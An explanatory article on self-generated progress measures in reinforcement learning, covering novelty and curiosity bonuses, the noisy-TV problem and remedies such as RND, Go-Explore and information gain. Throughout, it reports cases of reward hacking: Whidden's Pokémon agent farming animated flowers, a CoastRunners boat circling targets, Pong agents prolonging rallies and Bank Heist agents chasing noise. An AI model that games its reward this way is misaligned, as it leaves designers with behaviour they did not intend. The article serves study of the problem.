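# How self-generated progress measures in open-ended agents can diverge from intended goals

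## What a self-generated progress measure is, and how it can part from the task

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward normally comes from a task, such as points in a game, but many tasks give reward so rarely that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add a progress measure, a number that the agent or its training system computes to estimate how well exploration, learning or the task is going. The number stands in for something the designer cares about but cannot easily measure. Sometimes an agent learns to raise the number without improving what it stands for.

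A simple example is an agent that the programmer Peter Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game in which the player walks from town to town, catches creatures and fights the leaders of local gyms for badges. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Whidden's own account among 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning.

Whidden's first reward had nothing to do with badges. The program kept a store of shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at every step, using a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored items most similar to a new one. If no stored screen was close enough, the agent got a reward and the new screen went into the store. Write x for the current screen, xᵢ for the stored ones, d for the distance between two images and τ for the threshold. The rule is then:

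bonus = 1 if the smallest d(x, xᵢ) is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise

The reward was meant to get the agent to walk around. A new street or forest looks unlike any stored picture, so the agent earns one point for going somewhere new and none for going back. (The one-point figure comes from a press account, GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*.) At first this worked, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it got stuck in a part of the first town where the water and flowers are animated and other characters walk around. These things move separately, so their combinations kept producing pictures that differed slightly from every stored one, and the threshold was low enough for a slight difference to earn a point. Whidden found that these rewards were "much easier to farm than continuing to the next town".

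Whidden fixed this by raising τ. Ripples and petals change a small part of the screen, while a walk into a new area changes most of it, so a higher threshold can stop rewarding ripples and still reward new places. The agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The fix was easy partly because Whidden could see where the agent was standing, and partly because ripples and petals changed fewer pixels than a new area did. In a game with full-screen weather effects, there might have been no threshold that separated the weather from new areas. Whidden later dropped the screen comparison. Version 2 of the code in Whidden's public repository, *PWhiddy/PokemonRedExperiments*, bases the exploration reward on map coordinates. With that and some other changes, the agent gets as far as Cerulean City, where the second gym is.

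### Return, sparse reward and the bonus

An agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. Receiving one point at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Small, steady rewards can therefore outweigh a large reward that comes much later. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent playing Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader. This makes it hard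 to work out which of those actions deserve credit.

Rewards this infrequent are called sparse. Agents usually explore by following their current policy and occasionally taking a random action. This works when nearly every action brings some reward, because a lucky variation raises the score at once, but it fails when rewards are sparse. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) gives the standard counterexample, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent scores only when it picks up an object or reaches the exit of a room. If a reward takes 20 particular button presses in a row, with eight buttons to choose from, random pressing succeeds about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The odds are better in real games, which allow detours, but until the first success every policy earns zero, so the agent has no reason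 to prefer one to another. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a test maze from the game Doom in which the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps and the only reward is a single point at the end.

A designer can write some intermediate rewards by hand, but this takes expert knowledge and can be circular. Aubret and colleagues observe that to reward a robot properly for getting nearer to the exit of a maze, the designer has to compute the shortest path, which is the problem the robot was supposed to solve. Hand-written rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the in-game score instead. At a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

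Intrinsic reward is the alternative: a bonus that the agent generates from its own experience, for instance for novelty or surprise. The reward the designer attaches to the task itself is the task reward (the literature says "extrinsic"). Most systems add the two:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

Here β is the bonus weight, which sets how much a unit of bonus counts relative to a unit of task reward. The learning algorithm uses only the total, r. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the learning processes work the same way whether a reward signal is intrinsic or extrinsic, so the designer needs no new learning machinery. The problem is that nothing in r distinguishes the task reward from the bonus that was meant to help the agent earn it. Until the agent finds its first task reward, r consists only of bonus. Once both parts are present, the size of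 β can change which policy is best under r.

Other agents get a progress measure by setting goals. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as input along with the state s, so one network can learn to reach many goals. In a maze, every position can serve as a goal, and the reward can rise as the agent gets closer to it. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, distinguish the goal an agent was aiming at from the goal its behaviour achieved, and call agents autotelic if they generate all their goals internally. Progress for such an agent may just be its success rate on goals it chose, and a high rate can mean strong skills or easy goals.

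These ideas date back to at least 1991. Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) rewarded a controller whenever its world model, the part that predicts what it will observe next, was wrong. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) pointed out that in a partly random environment, such a controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward even though the model cannot improve. The second paper proposed rewarding improvement in the model's reliability instead, and added this reward to an external one. In the 2000s, Barto and others tied intrinsic reward to learning reusable skills, and Pathak and colleagues later applied prediction error to deep networks that learn from images. More than thirty years after Schmidhuber's papers, Whidden's agent ran into a problem similar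 to the one he had identified.

### What "open-ended" means

Agents need scores of their own most when nobody can say in advance what they will be doing. Researchers call such agents open-ended, and the term has several definitions. In the one that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing agent, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

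- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The test requires a system to be both novel and learnable to an observer. It is novel if an observer who stops studying it will always meet something harder to predict later, and learnable if further study improves the observer's predictions. Random static on a television fails because the observer soon learns that static is all there is, and from then on nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary, unrelated channels also fails, since each jump may be a surprise but the old channels don't help predict the next one. The flowers in Pokémon Red would not qualify either, because an observer who has learned how they move has little left to find out, yet Whidden's bonus rewarded them. A rule that only checks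 whether a screen differs from the stored ones tests for a crude kind of novelty, but not for learnability.

Sigaud and colleagues use a weaker definition. They call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still go on to produce something the observer considers new. They admit that an undemanding observer would accept a trivial process, such as one that sets the goal of counting to N for ever larger N. Their paper also gives a simple argument for self-generated measures. If designers cannot anticipate the tasks, they cannot supply reward functions for them in advance. If no person is watching when an unforeseen task turns up, the agent or its training system has to score it.

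Existing systems meet these definitions partly or temporarily. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, whose behaviour showed little further novelty after about a month of training. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) use the definition based on novelty and learnability but apply it more widely, to language-model agents that keep memories, acquire skills and revise their own instructions. They place these agents on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended systems.

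Sheth and colleagues argue that alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people intend, takes a different form in open-ended systems. These systems have no fixed, explicit objective, so there is no predefined reward to compare their behaviour with. This is a little too strong for agents that learn from a bonus, because they do have an objective. The designer can usually write down its formula, but has no fixed list of the situations in which the formula will give a bonus.

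### Who writes the score

Aubret and colleagues distinguish rewards by whether they depend on what the agent has already experienced. An extrinsic reward, such as a score the designer wrote by hand, is a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on past experience. An intrinsic reward, such as a measure the agent computes, compares new information with old. If a designer awards ten points for a gym badge, the badge is worth ten points whatever the agent saw on the way. Whidden's agent, by contrast, earned a point for a view of the pond only if the store held nothing like it.

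The test works, but it doesn't show how much of the measure came from Whidden, who chose the image comparison, the threshold and the reward. The agent supplied only the contents of the store. The later coordinate reward is closer to hand-written, because Whidden also specified which variable matters. Barto doubts that a clean line exists and prefers a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. On this view, whether a reward comes from inside or outside the agent does not settle whether it is intrinsic. An animal's nervous system generates all of its reward signals, including the one that follows a pat on the head, and curiosity usually needs an outside object to trigger it.

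A designer who writes a score by hand can, in principle, list beforehand the events that earn points. Nobody can make that list before training when the designer supplies the formula and the agent supplies the data, because which events earn points at step one million depends on the 999,999 steps before it. Hand-written scores can also produce unexpected behavior. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that learned from the game's own points circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Anyone could have found that loophole by studying the course, whereas Whidden's loophole depended on what was already in the store, and even on how the agent had filled it.

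### Three ways of parting

A progress measure can part from the task by mismeasurement, by exploitation or by crowding out.

Mismeasurement means that a number that may work very well under the conditions its designer had in mind tracks the wrong quantity under other conditions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with a bonus for prediction error and no game reward, using the game score only to evaluate them. The agents outscored a random player in 75% of the games with one way of encoding the screen and in 70% with another. In Breakout, for example, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the bonus and the score rise together. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers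 are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. Beating a random player is a weak test, though, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random. The link between surprise and progress depended on how the games were designed, so it can fail in an environment that nobody designed to be played.

Exploitation begins when learning leads the agent to the places where the measure is wrong. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour brought in reward, and an error in the agent's favour brings in reward as reliably as a success. The agent therefore learns to repeat behaviour that triggers these errors, whereas errors that fell at random along its path might do little harm. The danger grows if the agent can produce the error itself, for example by operating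 a source of randomness.

Crowding out can happen even when the measure is accurate and nobody has gamed it. For example, a Pokémon agent whose bonus detects new places perfectly might visit every house and cave on the map and never fight a gym leader, because exploring earns more total reward than pursuing the task.

In Whidden's agent, mismeasurement turned into exploitation. The difference between screens was a fair proxy for distance travelled while the agent was indoors, but not after it reached the animated town. Training then kept the agent at the spot where the proxy failed. Dharna and colleagues argue that this trap required three things together: a reward for novelty, random animation in the game, and an agent that saw raw pixels. They argue that an agent that registered only the presence of flowers would have escaped this trap, but might have been caught by something else it could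 still perceive.

The case is poor evidence of crowding out. Whidden describes the novelty bonus as the project's first reward function and mentions no task reward that it could have outweighed. The fix also suggests that crowding out was not the problem, since raising τ changed what counted as new but not the size of each reward. The agent moved on once the flowers stopped producing reward, so the case also gives no sign that it had acquired a lasting goal of watching flowers, which would be a separate failure.

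## Rewarding surprise and novelty, and the noisy-TV problem

The bonus for Whidden's Pokémon agent came from comparing each new screen with a store of old ones. Most research on exploration replaces the store with a neural network and measures how badly the network predicts something about what the agent sees. A network usually predicts well what appeared often in its training, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached somewhere unfamiliar. This works as long as unfamiliarity is the main cause of error. It fails on a television showing static, because the error stays high however long the agent watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and use the name for any source of endless unpredictable observations.

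### From prediction error to reward

Pathak and colleagues and, a year later, Burda and colleagues computed the bonus in much the same way. Write x for the current observation, a for the action and x′ for the next observation. At each step:

1. An embedding network turns x into a list of numbers, φ(x), known as its features. In the Doom agent, four small grey frames became 288 numbers.
2. A forward model f, which is a simple world model, takes φ(x) and the action a and predicts the features of the next observation.
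3. The agent acts and sees x′, and the embedding network computes the actual features, φ(x′).
4. The agent receives the squared error as its reward: bonus = ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖².
5. Training adjusts f to make that same error smaller.

The last step makes the bonus fade with repetition. The policy learns to seek out transitions that f predicts badly, but each visit trains f further on them, so the agent has to move on to other transitions to keep receiving the bonus.

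The embedding matters because raw pixels are a poor prediction target. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the pixel error stays high and the agent stays interested in the leaves, though they have no bearing on anything it might do. Agents that predicted pixels directly did badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues compared the methods.

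### What each bonus is meant to ignore

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that record only what the agent can control and what can affect it, such as a car with another driver. To get them, they trained φ on a side task in which a second network receives the features of two successive observations and predicts the action the agent took between them. Moving leaves don't help predict the action, so training doesn't push φ to record them. A step forward shifts the whole view, so φ has to keep information about the walls and doors. These are called inverse-dynamics features because the network infers the action from its effect.

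To test inverse-dynamics features, Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the Doom agent's view with white noise, with the goal about 270 steps away by the best route. The agent using these features still got a perfect score, while the one that predicted pixels struggled, though it had solved the same task without the noise. However, training φ on the side task can also discard information that matters. An approaching car may reveal no more about the agent's last action than the leaves do, so φ can lose it too. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible drawback.

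*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, a method that computes an exploration bonus without predicting the future. It uses a target network with fixed random weights and a predictor network that learns to copy the target's output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The target's output for a given picture is always the same, so the predictor has a fixed answer to learn. If the agent tosses a coin, a forward model has to predict heads or tails beforehand. The RND predictor is given the picture of the coin after it has landed, and once it has been trained on both faces it makes almost no error on either. The method is therefore meant to respond only to how unfamiliar the present observation is and to ignore chance in what happens next.

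Visit counts are the oldest and simplest version of this idea. If the agent has been in state s n times, the bonus is 1/n or 1/√n. Counting fails when nearly every screen is unique, so researchers use pseudo-counts, which come from a model of how likely each observation is and are higher for screens similar to those seen before. RND also works like an approximate count. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, its error on a rare digit fell as the predictor trained on more examples of that digit.

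### Why chance defeats prediction error

Suppose that the forward model is perfect, so that it has the true probability p(x′) of every possible next observation. In the general form of the bonus that Burda and colleagues start from, the reward is the surprisal, −log p(x′), which is large for unlikely outcomes. Its average is

expected bonus = −Σ p(x′) log p(x′),

which is the entropy of the transition, the standard measure of how uncertain an outcome is. It is zero when the outcome is certain, one bit for a fair coin, and 100 bits for 100 fair coins. An agent with nothing left to learn would therefore still earn a bonus, and the best policy under that bonus would go wherever the outcome is most random.

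Squared error behaves similarly. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) point out in *Curiosity-Critic* that a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and more training can't remove the error caused by the spread around that average.

Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and it watches a screen of 100 pixels, each randomly black (0) or white (1) at every look. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25, so the agent gets a reward of 25 at every look, forever. In a room that always looks the same, an untrained model that predicts 0.5 everywhere also starts with an error of 25. If practice halves the error at each visit, the rewards are 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, for a total of 50. The screen gives the same total after two looks, and at a discount factor of 0.99, watching it forever is worth 2,500.

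The first look earns the same bonus in both places, so the agent can't tell early on from the bonus which of them it can learn. New rooms could compete with the screen if each step led to another one. But suppose the agent has to walk ten steps through familiar corridors, which earn no bonus, to reach each new room. Its best plan is then to look around each room for about three steps and leave, which earns an average of 3.4 per step, compared with 25 for watching the screen.

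A random network or a count can handle a small source of randomness but not always a large one. A single flickering pixel has two states, and once the agent has seen either one 100 times, the count bonus 1/√n for that state has fallen to 0.1. The screen of 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible pictures. The agent will almost never see the same one twice, so an exact count gives the full bonus each time. This may be why researchers disagree about counts. Pathak and colleagues say that counts share the flaw of prediction error, while Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, cite earlier work in which counts reliably avoided noisy TVs in simple grid worlds.

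A display with only a few possible pictures can still distract an agent, depending on the alternative. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a machine with an alarm that will ring once, at an unknown time, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off, and playing with the display, which shows random digits and colours. The agent already knows the probabilities behind the display, so it can learn nothing from watching it. They prove that every policy that maximises a surprise bonus skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor. So does every policy that maximises a certain count bonus over 64 steps or more, although the agent can see only four different symbols. After an inspection the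 agent sees mostly the same symbol, and the count bonus falls faster for one symbol than for four.

They built the machine to make this point, and their proof concerns perfect optimisers, not what an agent would learn in training. But it shows that more training or a better learning algorithm would not remove the attraction to noise, because the noisy choice is the best one under these bonuses.

### Curious agents in 54 environments

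In 2018 it was unclear how much this mattered in practice. The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. The agents in the games had no task reward. They also got no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. For example, an agent that earns a point for every step it stays alive will score well at Breakout.

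Agents with inverse-dynamics features beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, though the share was closer to 71% for most of the training period. With more computing power, the Mario agent found 11 levels, as well as secret rooms and bosses. Curious agents did worse than random play in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

Burda and colleagues attribute the good scores largely to game designers, who lead players from one new thing to the next. Restarting also makes losing unattractive in other games, as it did in Breakout. Dying is boring because it returns the agent to the beginning, the part it has seen most often, so the agents learned to avoid dying without any penalty.

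Even in a designed game such as Pong, curiosity can diverge from the task. As the curious agent trained, its games got longer but its score levelled off. It had learned to keep the ball bouncing, which the curiosity bonus rewarded, instead of winning points. When curious agents played both sides, the rallies lasted so long that the game program broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

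The researchers saw no noisy-TV effect in these games, so they built a maze to test for it. The maze had nine rooms, with the agent starting in the first and a single point of task reward in the ninth, the farthest away. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with inverse-dynamics features and with features from a fixed random network, though some runs did eventually reach the goal consistently with long enough training.

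### Why a remote control defeats inverse-dynamics features

Inverse-dynamics features had passed the white-noise test because white noise flickers whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help the network predict the agent's last action. A television with a remote control is different because the channel changes when the agent presses the button. The network can therefore detect a button press by checking whether the picture changed. Since φ processes each observation separately, it can't directly encode that the channel changed. It has to encode enough about each picture for the network to tell the old channel from the new one.

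The forward model then has to predict the description of the new channel from that of the old one and the button press. Because the channel is random, the prediction fails and the agent collects a large bonus. *CIG* (2026), which presents another exploration method and tests it against such distractors, describes the condition as one in which the agent has full control over when the picture refreshes but none over what appears. The filter of Pathak and colleagues removes only what the agent does not influence, so it cannot remove something that the agent influences but cannot predict.

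Mavor-Parker and colleagues repeated the experiment in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents with inverse-dynamics features and agents with RND both did well in the original games but badly when the photographs were added. RND should in principle be unaffected by randomness, but it still rewards unfamiliar pictures, and a large set of photographs provides them for a long time.

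The damage can be milder. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent in a small grid world spent two to four times as much of each episode in the room with the noisy TV as an agent that trained by aiming at a goal. Yet its success rate fell by about 11%, against 8% for the other agent. The RND agent also covered far more of the possible states, 91% against 36%, but the noise had created many of them. Coverage is therefore a misleading measure of exploration here, because it counts noise as novelty, just as the RND bonus does.

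### Noise without a television

In the random network distillation (RND) paper, the noisy-TV problem arose without an added distractor. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers commonly run Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for errors in a forward model's predictions. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, sticky actions make it partly random whether the agent crosses into the next room. Because the two rooms look completely different, this uncertainty about a single step causes a large error in predicting the whole screen. The agent averaged 400 points at the end of training, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent, which did not have to predict the crossing.

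The problem is harder to spot in Bank Heist, another Atari game, because the score rises anyway. The player drives a getaway car around a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed in videos of curious agents that the car kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, since neither the explosions nor the new banks were predictable. Occasionally a bank appeared on top of the car, which earned points. They also found that the car covered much less of the maze just as the score began to rise. This weakens the evidence from the 54 environments, because a curious agent that beats random play at an Atari game may have found a source of noise that happens to earn points instead of exploring the game well.

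The same trap can arise in a world with no randomness. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its task, or an incomplete view of the world can each cause it. Suppose a light flashes on every tenth step, and the forward model sees only the current frame and has no clock. Its best prediction for the light is 0.1, with an average squared error of 0.09 at every step, and more practice will not reduce it. The light is effectively random to this model, though a model with memory could learn the pattern after one or two flashes. Similarly, a computer's random number generator follows an exact rule, but no ordinary forward model will discover it.

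The bonus therefore doesn't distinguish uncertainty that more data could remove from uncertainty due to chance or to the limits of the model itself. RND avoids some of this because the designer can choose a target network that the predictor is able to copy. But after collecting all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to survive and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

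The bonus also did little to help with plans that require restraint. The first level of the game has six locked doors and four keys, and each key works once. The last two doors stand one behind the other, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and save two keys for them. Opening a door earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving a key is too small to make up for forgoing those points. The agent completed the level only occasionally.

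### When the bonus runs out in the wrong place

All the failures so far come from a bonus that lasts too long, but a bonus can also disappear too soon. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe intrinsic reward as a resource that the agent consumes. They give the example of an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It enters the west maze first and explores half of it, using up the bonus as it goes. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that one to the end. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the path there no longer earns a bonus, and the network has probably forgotten the way because training on the east maze overwrote what it had learned about the west. They call this failure detachment.

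The bonus has measured novelty correctly here, since the explored half of the west maze is familiar. But the agent learns about a distant bonus only through the states on the way to it. Aubret and colleagues explain that the agent would have to keep an accurate estimate of the value of a place it no longer visits, and that neural networks are bad at this.

One could let the bonus grow back over time. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes Richard Sutton's 1990 bonus, which increased with the time since the agent last visited a state. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent may then repeat the same cycle, exploring half of one maze and abandoning it for the other maze.

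A related failure is called derailment. An agent that has found a promising place has to get back there before it can explore further, but most algorithms add random actions along the way, which can knock it off course. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the route takes 300 exact steps, the agent arrives on about one attempt in 20.

Go-Explore deals with both by keeping a record outside the network:

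1. It stores an archive of the different situations it has reached, which Ecoffet and colleagues call cells, with the best sequence of actions leading to each.
2. It picks a cell, with a preference for those that look promising, such as ones it has seldom visited.
3. It goes back to that cell without exploring on the way, either by restoring a saved state of the game or by following a policy trained to get there.
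4. It explores from there, for instance with 100 random actions, and adds any new cells to the archive.

In the example, the archive would still contain the halfway point of the west maze after the agent had finished the east one. Every cell keeps some chance of being selected, so no frontier is permanently abandoned. A later stage trains a network to imitate the best sequences under sticky actions, because a memorised sequence fails as soon as anything changes.

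Without any game-specific knowledge, this method averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, when the best methods with intrinsic reward scored about 11,500. The comparison does not prove that detachment had held those methods back, because restoring a saved game is a large advantage in itself, and an agent in the real world cannot do it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) partly addressed this problem with a version that had to return to each cell using a trained policy. It averaged 97,728 points, though its cells relied on game-specific knowledge of the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held.

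Their robot experiment is a better-controlled comparison. A simulated arm got a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore quickly found solutions for all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus over the same cells found no reward, even after 50 times as much experience, and reached only a fraction of the cells. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Since both methods used the same definition of novelty, the difference cannot come from the definition. But Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difference to derailment, so the experiment is weaker evidence about detachment.

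The archive has the same problem as the bonuses it replaces, because somebody still has to decide what counts as new. In the first Atari version, a cell was the game screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, which merged most small changes. A television that filled the screen would still produce new cells continually, and the archive would fill with static, as Whidden's store filled with ripples and petals.

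Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, kept the bonus but changed where the agent earns it. With N(s) for the number of visits to s, their agent gets the following for a step from s to s′:

bonus = max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

In the full method, the agent gets this reward only the first time it reaches s′ in an episode. The reward is close to zero for a step between two familiar places or two equally new ones. It is large only when the agent steps from a familiar place into a new one, so a long unexplored corridor is no more attractive than a short one.

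Zhang and colleagues compared the simple version of their bonus with an ordinary count bonus in a toy world of four corridors, 40, 10, 30 and 10 steps long. The count-based agent made about 66,000 visits to the first corridor and 8,000 to the second, and the corridors it visited most varied a lot between runs. With the new bonus, the agent visited each corridor between 25,000 and 29,000 times. In a chain of seven rooms, an RND agent was still stuck in the fifth after nearly 10 million steps, while the BeBold agent had explored all seven in under 5 million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the noisy-TV problem, because a random change in the scene can also look like a step across the frontier. They suspect this is why it did poorly on a task with moving obstacles.

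## Rewarding learning instead of surprise

A prediction-error bonus can trap an agent in front of a television because it rewards aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be reduced, as much as epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove. An agent in a new room and an agent watching static can make equally large errors, but only the one in the new room can expect its errors to shrink. Several methods try to reward only epistemic uncertainty. Since the agent observes only the total error, each method has to estimate how much of that error more data would remove.

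### Information gain and disagreement

In principle, the cleanest solution is to reward changes in the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a probability for every possible model θ of its world and updates these probabilities when it sees new data D. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the information gain as the distance between the new beliefs and the old ones:

information gain = Σ p(θ | D) log [p(θ | D) / p(θ)]

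If the data leave the beliefs unchanged, the gain is zero, however surprising the data were.

Suppose an agent can toss one of two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent considers these equally likely. The first coin's result has an entropy of 1 bit. The second coin will land heads with probability 0.75, so its result has an entropy of only 0.81 bits. A surprise bonus therefore favours the first coin, although the agent can learn nothing from tossing it. The expected information gain is zero for the first coin and 0.31 bits for the second. Tails would prove that the second coin is fair, and heads would make it more likely that both of its sides are heads.

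This is easy to compute for two hypotheses. For a neural network, the agent would need a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's weights. Hou and colleagues note that the usual approximations, such as Bayesian neural networks, require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

A common substitute is an ensemble. The agent trains several world models f₁, f₂, … on its experience, starting each from different random weights, and gets a reward where their predictions differ:

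bonus = variance of f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …

In a new place, three models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the brightness of a pixel, which gives a variance of 0.06. If the pixel is random, all three will eventually settle near the average of 0.5. Their errors stay large, but the disagreement disappears and so does the bonus. The drawback is the extra compute needed to train several models. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) add in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the models in an ensemble often converge to the same outputs too early. The bonus then vanishes while there is still something to learn.

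### Estimating the noise and removing it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network with two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how far off that prediction is likely to be, as a variance σ̂². For each pixel, the agent's reward is

bonus = (actual − predicted)² − η · σ̂²

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. Nobody tells the network which pixels are noisy. It learns σ̂² because its training loss, in the simplest version, is ½ × (squared error / σ̂² + log σ̂²). Predicting a large variance reduces the first term but increases the second, and the best compromise is to set σ̂² to the average squared error. For a random black-or-white pixel, both the average error and the predicted variance end up at 0.25, so with η = 1 the bonus averages zero.

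The weakness is that average error also includes error due to ignorance. In a new but perfectly regular room, the network may learn to expect large errors before it learns what the room looks like, and the subtraction then cancels the bonus for exploring. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to remove only the error due to chance, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable in the unfamiliar territory a curious agent is supposed to explore.

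Their method was nevertheless effective against the random photographs that had distracted other agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. It outperformed random network distillation (RND) and inverse-dynamics features when the photographs were available, but those two methods still performed better in the original games.

Jarrett and colleagues reward the agent for outcomes that it can't explain even in hindsight, which lets them avoid estimating the amount of noise. In their example, someone bets that a hidden die shows six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, which fully explains the loss to anyone who knows the rules.

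The method uses a network that sees the state x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a summary z of whatever was unpredictable. A second network then tries to reconstruct the outcome from x, a and z. The bonus has two parts:

bonus = (1/λ) · ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + dependence of z on x and a

The first part is the reconstruction error, and λ sets its weight. The second part penalises the summarising network if z reveals the state or action that came before. Without this penalty, the summary could be a copy of the outcome, which would make every reconstruction perfect and leave no bonus for anything new. A copied picture of the next room would usually reveal which room the agent had just left, but the roll of a die reveals nothing about the bet. A third network estimates how much z reveals by learning to tell real combinations of x, a and z from mismatched ones.

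Jarrett and colleagues added the method to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity algorithm that predicts learned features. In a small maze where doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore got stuck doing nothing. The hindsight version explored as well with the noise as without it. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore stalled almost immediately, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. These comparisons used three runs each, and a wider test on ten games used only one.

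The two methods gave different results on Bank Heist, where curious agents had kept driving in and out of the maze. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted the predicted noise, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. In the experiments by Jarrett and colleagues, agents that escaped the trap also scored much higher. The algorithms differ in other ways too, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But you can't tell from a change in score whether an agent has stopped chasing noise.

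### Measuring improvement over time

Another approach is to watch whether the error falls. Learning progress means the improvement of the agent's predictions or skill over time, as opposed to its current error. Bhaskara and Wang write the simplest version of Schmidhuber's second 1991 proposal as

bonus = e(before update) − e(after update)

where e is the prediction error on the step the agent has just taken, and the model makes one training update on that same step. Noise should earn nothing, because nobody can get better at predicting it.

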